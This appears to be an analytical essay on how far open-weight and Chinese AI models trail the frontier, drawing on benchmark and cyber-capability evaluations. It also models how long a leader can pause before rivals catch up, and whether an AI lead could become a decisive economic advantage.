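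Most measurements of the lag compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The strongest closed models are American, and in 2026 most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The lag between open and closed models is therefore also a rough guide to China's lag behind the United States.

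### Open models on Epoch's index

In October 2025, Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best open model had trailed the best model overall by an average of three months and about 7 points since January 2023. Jack Edwards and Emberson repeated the comparison for Epoch AI in May 2026 and found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points since January 2026.

The lag on each day is the time since the latest date on which the frontier model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. To test this, all the scores were re-estimated many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and the open model counted as level if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the re-estimates. This test is lenient, since a model that is probably worse can still pass it. Requiring the open model to have the higher score raises the 2026 lag from four months to six.

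The gap in points is the difference between the two best scores, averaged over all days, with no such leniency. The table converts each of Epoch's figures into the other unit using the pace at which scores were rising at the time. For the earlier period, that pace is an average of two rates, about 8 points a year until April 2024 and 15 afterwards.

| | January 2023 to October 2025 | January to May 2026 |
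|---|---|---|
| Pace of the frontier | 12 points a year | 14 points a year |
| Lag, as Epoch reports it | 3 months | 4 months |
| The same lag in points | 3 | 4.7 |
| Gap, as Epoch reports it | 7 points | 8 points |
| The same gap in months | 7 | 7 |

The lenient lags are too short to explain the gaps. The strict lag of six months fits much better because it converts to 7 points, close to the 8 that Epoch found.

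The two periods are a weak test of whether the lag or the gap stayed constant. The earlier one already includes 19 months of faster progress, so the average pace rose by only about a sixth between them. A constant lag would have widened the gap from 7 points to about 8, which is what Epoch found. The figures therefore slightly support a constant lag, but they do not rule out a constant gap of 7 points, which is at the bottom of Epoch's 90 percent interval of 7 to 11. They give no sign that the lag shrank.

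Even this slight lean may be an artefact. Epoch re-estimates old scores whenever new results come in. In October 2025 it put OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 roughly 7 points apart, but in its May 2026 table they are less than 3 points apart. Re-estimation could easily produce a one-point change between two editions of the index. The second period is also only five months long, so a single strong release could move its average a lot.

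The frontier advances in jumps, which makes any single measurement of a lag imprecise. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. That is better than GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and worse than Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5), so Kimi was between five and eight months behind. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. That put the frontier almost 8 points above Kimi, although Kimi's lag had grown by only three days.

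Results on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, include models from before the speed-up. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, it took more than a year for an open model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1, the first highly capable open reasoning model, came only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, but it did not catch up with the closed models. The four months are therefore the time a follower took to adopt the new method, not the time it took to match the leader's results.

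The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found in December 2025 that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed over two years, to between four and eight months according to external data. By that account, the lag fell while progress sped up, but this does not show that faster progress shortens lags. Open developers started far behind, and a follower that begins to invest seriously will gain on the leader at any pace of progress.

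### Lags on cyber tasks

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

AISI used two kinds of test. One consists of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, at four levels from novice to expert. Each model got five attempts at each task. At all four levels, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older.

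The other kind is a simulated attack on a company network. The main one has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model attempted it ten times. GLM-5.2 kept up with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability even when new. The lag was longer on long tasks than on short ones. AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

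In these tests, a shorter lag can come with a wider capability gap. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier, at the level of February. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. GLM-5.2 had matched none of that gain, so the gap may well have been wider than in 2025, when the lag was longer. AISI says its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump.

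yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found the same pattern on a general index by the company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already stood at 60.

By October 2026, open models had not clearly passed the April jump. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 on a separate index of hacking ability. Epoch AI built the first version of that index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack. Six to seven months before October is March or April, about when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. AISI and Epoch use different tests, so their figures don't show that the lag grew from four months to seven over the summer.

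Lyptus Research, in a study described by The Decoder, measured hacking ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. On 291 tasks, this length has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models trailed by about 5.7 months. At the faster rate, that lag means the leader can complete tasks twice as long as the follower can, compared with 1.5 times as long at the slower rate.

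The amount of computing a tester allows has an even bigger effect. GPT-5.3-Codex went from tasks of 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when it was allowed ten million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) instead of two million. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, this equals ten months of progress, more than the whole lag. AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but tokens from open models cost less. One run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the same money, someone could run the DeepSeek model about 70 times as long, which would make up for part of the gap, at least on tasks where the model doesn't get stuck.

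### China and the United States

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, concluded in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. The evaluation used nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek could not have prepared for two of them, because CAISI built one itself and the other's questions are not public.

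Eight months is the top of AI Futures Project's four-to-eight-month range and close to the seven-month average Epoch AI found for Chinese models since 2023. It is longer than the five months AISI measured for the same DeepSeek model on short hacking tasks. In July, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking ability of any open model at its release but was significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

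Shortly afterwards Moonshot released Kimi K3, which reopened the argument. scaling01 reports that, of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. It came third on Artificial Analysis' index, behind those two models. The outside ranking deserves more weight because a company chooses which of its own results to publish, but even that ranking put the best Chinese model very near the top.

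| Who measured | On what | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Capabilities Index | Best open models, 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Capabilities Index | Best open models, early 2026 | 4 months (6 on the strict test) |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis' index | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Its own hacking tests | Open models, 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Its own hacking tests | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
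| Epoch AI | Index of hacking ability | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Judging furniture assembly from photos | Open models, September 2026 | about 7 months |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks, two of them held back | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | about 8 months |

General indices that rely mostly on public benchmarks give the shortest lags, while tests that the evaluator built or kept private tend to give longer ones. Edwards and Emberson note that open models do worse on private benchmarks than closed models, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. Training on a rival's answers could have a similar effect if the follower's model improves more on the kinds of question that benchmarks contain than on new problems. If this inflated an open model's score by 3 points, the true gap in early 2026 would have been 11 points instead of 8, and the lag two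 or three months longer.

Inflated scores matter little for a test of lag against gap if the inflation is about the same in every period. But if followers have become better at inflating their scores over the years, the gap could have widened while the index showed it as steady.

### Why followers keep up

Mertens and colleagues also estimated each developer's own efficiency, which they call its "secret sauce". They estimated that, with compute and release period held constant, Microsoft was 61 times as efficient as small developers and DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient. The efficiency gain shared by all developers was 7.5-fold over the whole period.

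Microsoft's 61-fold efficiency advantage is weak evidence that a secret could keep a rival behind for years, because it came from small models and Microsoft was not the leader. The data are much less clear for the companies at the frontier. The estimates imply that OpenAI was about ten times as efficient as small developers and Anthropic about nine times, but the margins of error are so wide that either company may have had no advantage. Much of the data on their models consists of outside estimates, because neither company publishes its models' sizes.

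Training compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without superior access to compute. But their analysis leaves out reasoning models, which have been the most capable models since late 2024.

Later models suggest that a follower can get close with a lot less compute. On Epoch's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one eleventh of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later and scored within 2 points of it. If the 7.5-fold gain from shared advances accumulated evenly, it amounts to about 3.4-fold a year, or 1.8-fold in that time. Something else must account for the remaining factor of six. (Epoch calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative, so the six could be a good deal smaller or larger.)

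Moonshot may have found better methods of its own or learned from the leaders' models, or its scores may overstate what Kimi can do. Mertens and colleagues cannot separate the first two explanations, because their definition of a developer's secret sauce includes "teacher models", stronger models that help train new ones. Part of what they count as private efficiency could therefore be knowledge that a follower took from a leader.

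The same study also found large differences in efficiency between models from the same developer. A model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. A follower may therefore appear to catch up because one of its models turned out unusually well, then fall back with the next.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) examines where developers improve, using LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) ratings from March 2024 to September 2026 for 422 models from 59 organisations. For each new model from 12 frequent releasers, the paper compares the improvement in each of eight categories, such as coding or creative writing, with how far the developer had trailed the best rival in that category. The comparison allows for each developer's usual progress in a category and for the whole field's progress in that quarter.

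Each extra 10 points of lag went with 4.8 points of extra improvement at the next release. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers and strongest among the weaker models. Random error would produce some of this relationship, because a model that scores badly by chance tends to be followed by one that scores better. But Raman and colleagues' checks suggest that chance alone does not explain the result.

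The 0.48 works much like the diffusion rate in Gan's equation, where the follower also gains more when the gap is wider. If a developer released a model every six months, 0.48 per release would come to about 11 percent a month, almost the same as the 10.6 percent Gan assumes. The agreement is partly luck, because a release every three months would give 22 percent and because the 0.48 also includes gains from the extra effort developers put into their own weak spots. Those gains aren't diffusion from the leader, so diffusion alone is probably slower.

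Raman and colleagues also found that the gaps between models had narrowed. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model fell by 53 percent, and the gap between the leader and the fiftieth fell by 66 percent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold. This narrowing continues the convergence that Abiri found between American and Chinese models on the same site, and is the strongest evidence against a gap that grows as progress speeds up.

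Comparing the best and tenth-best models by user votes has two weaknesses. First, when many more models compete, the tenth best will be closer to the best even if no developer has become better at catching up. Second, users vote on everyday requests, for which two good models may give answers that most people can't rank. As models improve, voters may stop noticing differences that still matter in research or hacking.

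### When convergence depends on the measure

*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a mathematical paper with no sample of its own, shows why a gap can narrow on one measure while widening on another. It compares a frontier developer whose compute spending grows exponentially with one whose budget stays fixed, while both benefit from better chips and algorithms. On any measure with a maximum, the fixed-budget developer catches up in the long run because both end up near that maximum. On a measure without a maximum, the gap normally lasts forever, unless the measure responds extremely weakly to compute.

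Suppose a task consists of separate steps, all of which must succeed, and the leader fails at 5 percent of steps while the follower fails at 10 percent. On a test with ten-step tasks, they score 60 and 35 percent. The leader can complete tasks of about 14 steps half the time, and the follower can do the same for tasks of about 7 steps. If both then cut their failure rates by a factor of 50, they score 99 and 98 percent, so the gap on the test almost vanishes. But the leader can now complete tasks of about 690 steps half the time, compared with about 350 for the follower.

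The paper does the same with METR's time horizons, using a hypothetical cheaper model that follows METR's trend at a slower pace from GPT-4 onwards. The gap in task length keeps growing, but the gap in the chance of completing a one-hour task first widens and then closes. On such a test, the follower would seem to be falling behind in the early years and catching up in the later ones, although nothing about the two developers had changed.

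The best chess programs still improve with more computing power, but a program on a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so the gap no longer matters to anyone who just wants to beat a human. In the same way, an open model that can reliably write a certain kind of attack is as dangerous for that purpose as a better one.

Epoch's index has no maximum, and according to the paper, capability scales of this kind rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute. If models' scores on the index converged, that would be hard to dismiss as a ceiling effect. So far, the scores of open and closed models have not converged.

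### Models that leaders keep back

Nearly all these lags are between models that outsiders can test. At 14 points a year, a seven-month delay like the one before GPT-4's release equals about 8 points, as much as the gap Epoch measured in early 2026. If a leader held its models back that long and the follower released its own immediately, the true gap would be twice the measured one.

A public ranking can be misleading about how far behind a developer is. Anthropic had already built Mythos Preview, one of the two models responsible for the jump in AISI's hacking tests, when it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Judged by Opus 4.7 alone, Anthropic was two months behind Google, because the model scored slightly below Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was two months older.

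Such delays don't change the trend in the lag if their length stays constant. But if leaders become more secretive as progress speeds up, as Buck and Anders expect, the gap between public models will hold steady or shrink while the actual gap grows.

No series of measurements yet covers a period in which AI strongly accelerated AI research. The speed-up of 2024 came mainly from reasoning models, and DeepSeek produced its own reasoning model only four months after OpenAI had shown that the method worked. If a leader's advantage came from an AI system that does research and is used only internally, rivals would have far less to copy. Until now, followers have also been able to rent many of the coding models that the leaders' engineers use.

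## What happens to a lead when the leader slows or stops

A leader may want to use its lead to slow down, perhaps to check its systems or protect them from theft. How long it can stop without losing its lead depends on the catch-up time, which in Gan's calibration is 12 months for a follower that trails by six months.

### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

The extra months come from diffusion, which slows as the follower runs out of the leader's discoveries to absorb. Suppose a leader and a follower both gain 1 point a month, with the follower 6 points behind. The follower's own research yields 0.2 points a month, and the other 0.8 come from the leader's knowledge. When the leader stops, the follower still has 6 points' worth of discoveries to absorb, so at first it hardly slows down. After six months it has covered 4.1 points, and with less left to copy, it is moving at less than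 half its old speed. The last 1.9 points take another six months, and by the end the follower gains only the 0.2 points a month from its own research.

Gan derives the catch-up time for any such pair. If G is the gap when the leader halts, and a and d are again the speed of the follower's own research and the diffusion rate, the gap after t months is

(G + a/d)e^(−dt) − a/d

This reaches zero when e^(dt) equals 1 + dG/a. Taking logarithms gives

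catch-up time = ln(1 + u)/d, where u = dG/a

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts. In the example, u = 0.8/0.2 = 4 and d = 0.8/6 = 0.133, so the catch-up time is ln(5)/0.133, or 12 months.

If the follower was keeping pace before the leader halted, the ratio of its catch-up time to the original lead depends only on s, the share of its progress that had come from diffusion. The ratio is −ln(1 − s)/s.

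| Share of the follower's progress from diffusion | Catch-up time divided by lead | Catch-up time for a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 6 months |
| 50% | 1.4 | 8 months |
| 80% | 2.0 | 12 months |
| 90% | 2.6 | 15 months |
| 99% | 4.7 | 28 months |

The formula assumes constant speeds. In Gan's full model, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress and d is 10.6 percent a month. The formula gives about 16 months for these values, but the model's follower needs only 12 because its own research speeds up over that time as it installs more chips and its AI improves.

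### How good the one-year figure is

Gan's lead and catch-up time both rest on AI Futures Project's judgements about China, so the 81 percent is not a measurement either. The group's August 2026 post on how the United States could slow its AI companies gives no calculation for either figure. The group says it spent most of a week on the proposals and considers none of them polished.

If diffusion supplies about 80 percent of China's progress, the group's lead of four to eight months corresponds to a catch-up time of eight to 16 months. If diffusion supplies half, the catch-up time is five and a half to 11 months.

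ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reaches a similar figure by a different method. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power, that advantage should give them a 13-month lead, which distillation shortens by about six and a half months. If American progress halted, the lead would last at most 13 months by these figures, because Chinese companies would by then have reached the same level without distillation. They would probably get there sooner, since they could keep copying the existing American models. ChinaTalk acknowledges that evidence on distillation is scarce, so this only modestly supports AI Futures Project's figure of one year.

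According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, tighter rules on renting chips and better defences against distillation could stretch China's lag to nine months. In Gan's model, halving the diffusion rate raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, even before the gap has had time to widen. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5.

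### A wider gap buys hardly any more time

In Gan's baseline takeoff, a growing advantage does not let the leader stop for longer before the follower catches up. The capability gap grows elevenfold if both sides go at full speed. But the time the follower would need to close the gap if the leader stopped never rises above its initial 12 months for long enough to help the leader, and at its lowest it is 9.9 months. Late in the takeoff the follower has more chips and much better AI of its own, so it can close a wide gap about as fast as it could have closed a narrow one at the start.

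A leader that plans to stop just before the most dangerous stage can't count on its larger capability gap to give it more time. It should expect rivals to catch up in about as many months as its original head start, or slightly fewer.

### Slowing down without stopping

A leader that merely slows down may keep its lead indefinitely. As the gap closes, the follower gains less from diffusion, until it has only its own research to rely on. It can't overtake the leader if the leader still progresses at least as fast as the follower can on its own.

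In the example, the follower's own research runs at a fifth of the leader's full speed, so the leader could slow down by almost 80 percent and stay in front. But the gap would shrink, leaving the leader less time if it later needed to stop altogether.

| Leader's speed | Gap eventually settles at | Catch-up time by then |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 points | 12 months |
| 75% | 4.1 points | 10 months |
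| 50% | 2.3 points | 7 months |
| 25% | 0.4 points | 1.7 months |
| 10% | the follower overtakes after 16 months | none |

By Gan's equations, if the leader in the example stops for six months and then returns to full speed, the gap falls from 6 points to 1.9 during the stop. It recovers to 4.1 six months after the restart and to 5.2 after a year. While the leader is stopped, the follower has less to copy, so it slows down too. A follower that did all its own research would not slow down, and the leader would lose a month of its lead for every month it stopped.

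In Gan's takeoff, the leader normally spends half its computing power on making its AI more capable. It could cut this to about 0.9 percent without losing the lead, but the takeoff would then last almost four years and the follower would finish just after it. The figure is so low because Gan's follower does very little research of its own. For a follower with 9 percent of the leader's computing power, which is closer to China's position, the same equation gives a minimum of 4.5 percent.

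AI Futures Project suggests that companies use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research whose results they publish. The remaining 5 percent would be plenty against Gan's follower and barely enough against the stronger one.

### Why the same gap is worth fewer months later

If both countries stop but keep installing chips, the capability gap stays the same. The later in the pause a follower secretly resumes, the less time it then needs to close the gap. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so under the square-root rule research speed doubles every year.

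The table shows how long a follower takes to catch up, depending on when in the pause it secretly resumes. In each case, the follower was six months behind when the pause began.

| Follower resumes | Gan's baseline follower | Follower that kept pace through its own research | Follower with the leader's computing power and no diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12.0 months | 6.0 months | 4.4 months |
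| After one year | 8.6 months | 3.3 months | 2.4 months |
| After two years | 5.7 months | 1.7 months | 1.2 months |

A follower with as much computing power as the leader needs less than six months to catch up, even at the start, because it has more chips than the leader had when it made the same progress. The baseline follower's catch-up time falls most slowly because diffusion in Gan's model doesn't speed up with more chips, though in reality distillation might.

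These numbers matter for anyone who has to verify a pause. Suppose inspectors need ten months to discover that the follower has resumed. If the follower resumed at the start of the pause, the leader would have two months left to respond. If it resumed a year into the pause, it would already have been ahead for more than a month when the inspectors found out.

Gan also asks how long such an agreement could last if both countries must find the inspections worth paying for. In his example, they are worth paying for only while the catch-up time is at least 6.9 months, and it falls below that after 18.9 months. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if they cost twice as much, the countries would never sign it. Gan made up the values that each country places on survival and control, so these figures only illustrate how strongly the result depends on the cost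 of inspection.

A leader that is overtaken during a pause can still win the race. If the baseline follower resumes at once and the leader waits for three years, the follower passes the leader's frozen level, but the leader still completes its takeoff first, in month 39.6. This happens because the follower has nobody to copy once it is in front, and the leader restarts with 64 times its original computing power. A secret restart is therefore a threat mainly if the follower can do something decisive with a temporary advantage.

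The same calculation shows a danger in long pauses. After a three-year pause, the leader's takeoff takes only 3.6 months instead of 18. AI Futures Project calls the unused computing power "dry tinder" and has proposed that the countries be able to destroy each other's chips if an agreement collapses. A shorter takeoff also leaves less time for diffusion. By Gan's equation, a small gap between two equally equipped rivals grows almost sevenfold in a takeoff of 3.6 months, compared with 1.5-fold in one of 18. So even if a pause keeps the capability gap constant, the gap can grow much more afterwards than it would have without the pause.

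### Whether to spend the lead

80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's AI adviser, as saying that America is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts."

Anthropic also wants a longer lead, partly for safety reasons. It argues that when Chinese companies are close behind, American ones feel pressure to release models without proper checks, and governments hesitate to regulate them. It also expects a large lead to improve the prospects for safety talks with China. On this view, a lead is valuable because it lets the leader be careful, which raises the question of when that care should begin.

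UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that in late 2026 Anthropic postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, while smaller research projects continued. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, six weeks of progress is 1.6 points. That is a small part of America's lead over China, but it could be enough for another American company to overtake Anthropic.

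Most current safety rules would shorten a lead by far less than a pause would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that requirements to test models and disclose safety policies add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training. It equates America's tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. At that rate, a 2 percent increase in training costs would use up three to six days of the lead. Selling advanced chips to China could reduce the advantage to about twofold, which would be worth only four to seven months. This is a good reply to people who oppose safety tests but favour chip exports. It doesn't settle whether America could give up the months of lead that a pause would use up.

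Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the US could slow down without giving up its real advantage, which is in chips. He puts the US advantage over China at nine to one, and a leading American company's advantage over its Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to one. When the two companies are equally capable, the American one's extra chips might make its research 1.9 times as fast, so it could let China come closer and then pull away again. Parrack also thinks a steadier pace might add little delay, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. His argument depends on export controls holding, and it would be weaker if China pooled its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs apart.

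ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or automated research to shrink America's lead but probably not eliminate it. It is more optimistic about rules that make companies test models for longer before release. If American companies held each model back for an extra six months, their Chinese rivals would wait six months longer to learn from it, and the true gap might even widen. The American models available to the public would lose some of their lead over Chinese ones, but the companies' internal models would stay as far ahead as before.

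Sacks's warning is strongest if China relies mainly on its own research, because it would then gain a month for every month that America stopped. If China progresses mostly by copying, America can recover much of the lead it gives up, provided it stops early enough, because there is less opportunity to recover from a delay near the end of the takeoff.

Unfortunately, AI Futures Project considers the end the most valuable time to slow down, because the systems are then most dangerous and also most useful for safety research. It suggests a limit on the risk that each company may run per month, which would slow companies most when their systems are most capable. In Gan's simulations, such a limit makes the leader's own development safer, but it lets an unrestrained follower come alongside at high capability. The chance of a catastrophe caused by either country rises from 80 to 97 percent. A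 low but steady research budget combined with more safety research brings it down to 41 percent. (The percentages follow from an assumed 75 percent risk in the leader's takeoff, so only the direction of the changes is informative.)

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) treats the lead as a deadline, meaning a limit on how long safety work may delay development. A limit on monthly risk lets the delay last as long as safety requires, whereas a deadline fixes the delay and lets the risk vary. A government that promises both may be unable to keep both promises.

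The benefit of a pause also depends on what happens to the follower's AI afterwards. If the leader stops for 12 months to do safety research, still finishes first, and by finishing ends the danger from the follower's systems, the simulated risk falls from 80 to 29 percent. If the follower completes its own takeoff regardless, the risk falls only from 99 to 94 percent. Spending the lead on safety therefore helps much more if the leader can share what it learns or protect the world from systems that others build.

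## Whether an AI lead becomes an economic lead

A country gains wealth and industrial strength from better AI only when companies use it, often in factories that the country doesn't own and with materials it doesn't have. This takes time, which rivals can use to catch up. But a richer country can buy more chips, which may help it stay ahead in AI.

### If larger economies grow faster

In an August 2025 article for Forethought, Tom Davidson asked whether the country that leads in AI could outgrow the rest of the world. With an economy that large, the country might gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He left out military responses and called his conclusions tentative.

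Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years, so countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. Davidson expects growth to accelerate once AI and robots can do all mental and physical work, because a country could then invest its output in more labour, which would produce more output to invest. He notes that most economists do not expect a significant acceleration. If each country's growth rate rises with the size of its own economy, along the hyperbolic curve described earlier, the largest economy grows fastest and its share of world output tends towards 100 percent.

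In one of Davidson's examples, the lead in years stays fixed while growth accelerates. If one economy is 50 percent larger than another and both grow at 3 percent a year, the smaller one is about 14 years behind. Suppose both follow the same accelerating path, still 14 years apart, until output doubles every two years. Output then doubles seven times in 14 years, so the larger economy is 128 times the size of the smaller and produces more than 99 percent of their combined output.

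The advantage in this example comes from starting with a larger economy, and a short lead in AI would do much less. If two economies of equal size followed the same growth path six months apart, and output doubled every two years, the leader would be only 1.19 times as large. For the leader to produce 99 percent of their combined output, output would have to double more than once a month.

### Trade, supply chains and imitation

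Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries trade, so growth depends on the size of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

He thinks the leader in AI might well come to produce most of the world's output. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 to 8 percent. If US output rose eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the US share would reach 73 percent. The same rise would give China 67 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce just over half.

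The British example is weak support, because after four centuries Britain still produced less than a tenth of the world's output. A small economy can grow quickly by selling to a world many times its size, but one that already produces a quarter of the world's output has less room to grow this way. The alliance is a better starting point, though by Davidson's figures its share is only 50.5 percent, and it would lose its majority if Australia left.

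His second objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and America would have to rediscover all of ASML's progress to replace them. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. If America had more than half of world output before the cut, it would still have more than half afterwards, and could then outgrow the rest. America might not have to stop trading suddenly, since it could threaten to stop and win a favourable deal, or withdraw gradually.

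The loss would be short-lived if growth were fast enough. An economy that doubles every year would take about 19 months to recover after shrinking to a third of its size, and one that doubles every week would take 11 days. But Davidson's example assumes that both sides lose equally. If a bloc with 60 percent of world output shrank to a third of its size and the rest of the world shrank to two thirds, the bloc's share would drop to 43 percent.

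Davidson finds the third objection, that technology spreads, fairly convincing. China and Japan grew faster than the United States for decades because they could adopt technology that others had already developed. It is disputed whether copying would speed up along with invention (see the section on diffusion), but the leader's companies will want to sell abroad either way. The buyer's whole country then learns something about how to make the product, and the price doesn't include that benefit. A perfectly coordinated America could charge for the benefit or refuse the sale, but competing companies would sell anyway.

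Davidson doubts that Americans would want to shut out other democracies by banning such sales. He thinks it more likely that America and its allies would extend their chip export controls to shut out authoritarian countries, or that a small group would take power in a coup and then block the sales.

A bloc that outgrew everyone else would also set a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer not to form the bloc at all. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

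He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading, and he doesn't know whether it would make that effort. Its dominance might also be temporary, because once technology approached its limits, the leader would stop growing and the others would catch up. To prevent this, the leader could claim resources in space while it was ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed 90 percent of the rest could keep its advantage even after its rivals had matched its technology.

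### Whether six months could be enough

Daniel Kokotajlo made a stronger claim in the discussion that followed. If takeoff is as fast as in *AI 2027*, he argued, China or maybe even Israel could outgrow the rest of the world with a six-month lead, provided nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. At a hundred times the normal pace, six months would equal 50 years of progress. (He conceded that a country with 5 percent of the world's computing power would not stay ahead for long if America had more than ten times as much.)

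Davidson agreed that the capability gap would be huge. He estimated that in a takeoff that fast, a six-month lead might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, who also thought four times as fast and were much smarter. But he replied that software gains must run out at some point, after which the followers would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If the world still had years of factory building left, the followers could catch up during that time.

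Kokotajlo accepted the reasoning but not the premise. He expects the industrial expansion to begin before the software gains end, and to be so fast that the leader has more than half of the world's useful productive capacity by the time its rivals have comparable AI. Davidson agreed that this would be enough. So they disagree mainly about how quickly an economy run by very advanced AI could multiply its factories, robots and power plants.

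The table shows how fast that would have to be for a leader to match the rest of the world within six months. The figures leave out anything the rest of the world builds in the meantime, so the actual pace would have to be faster.

| Leader's initial share of the world's productive capital | Doublings needed | Longest doubling time that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.6 | 3.8 months |
| 5% | 4.2 | 1.4 months |
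| 1% | 6.6 | 4 weeks |

Davidson first estimated that physical capital would double in about a year soon after AI reached the human level. At that rate, a country with a quarter of the world's capital would have only 32 percent after six months. He later decided he should have used the doubling time at the end of the software explosion, when AI would be far more capable. He was still unsure whether that doubling time would be less than three months.

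Existing companies could also slow the leader or take a share of its gains. ASML, for example, could refuse a bad offer, wait six months and deal with the follower instead. Kokotajlo thought that a company with vastly superhuman AI could buy ASML, steal its data or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson replied that much of ASML's knowledge is in people's heads and on machines with no internet connection. Rebuilding its production through its suppliers would take many months, which would use up most of the lead.

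The same calculation applies to a single AI company, which Davidson considers better coordinated than a country but less likely to outgrow the world. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion, so the company's capital would have to double every month to catch up. If it doubled every year, the company would have less than $1.7 trillion after nine months. After the exchange with Kokotajlo, Davidson thought such a company had a better chance than he had supposed, but he would still bet against it.

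### RAND's model of two blocs

An economic lead might also grow without an explosion in either software or industry. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, models a leading and a following bloc with three gaps between them:

- The technology gap is the difference in how productive each bloc's AI and production methods are.
- The deployment gap is the difference in how much AI labour each economy uses.
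- The hardware gap is the difference in the chips, data centres and energy available to run that AI.

Sytsma says a bloc has a decisive economic advantage if these gaps reinforce one another so strongly that no feasible policy would let the follower restore the balance in the time that matters. This is weaker than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, because it doesn't imply that the leader can force anyone to do anything.

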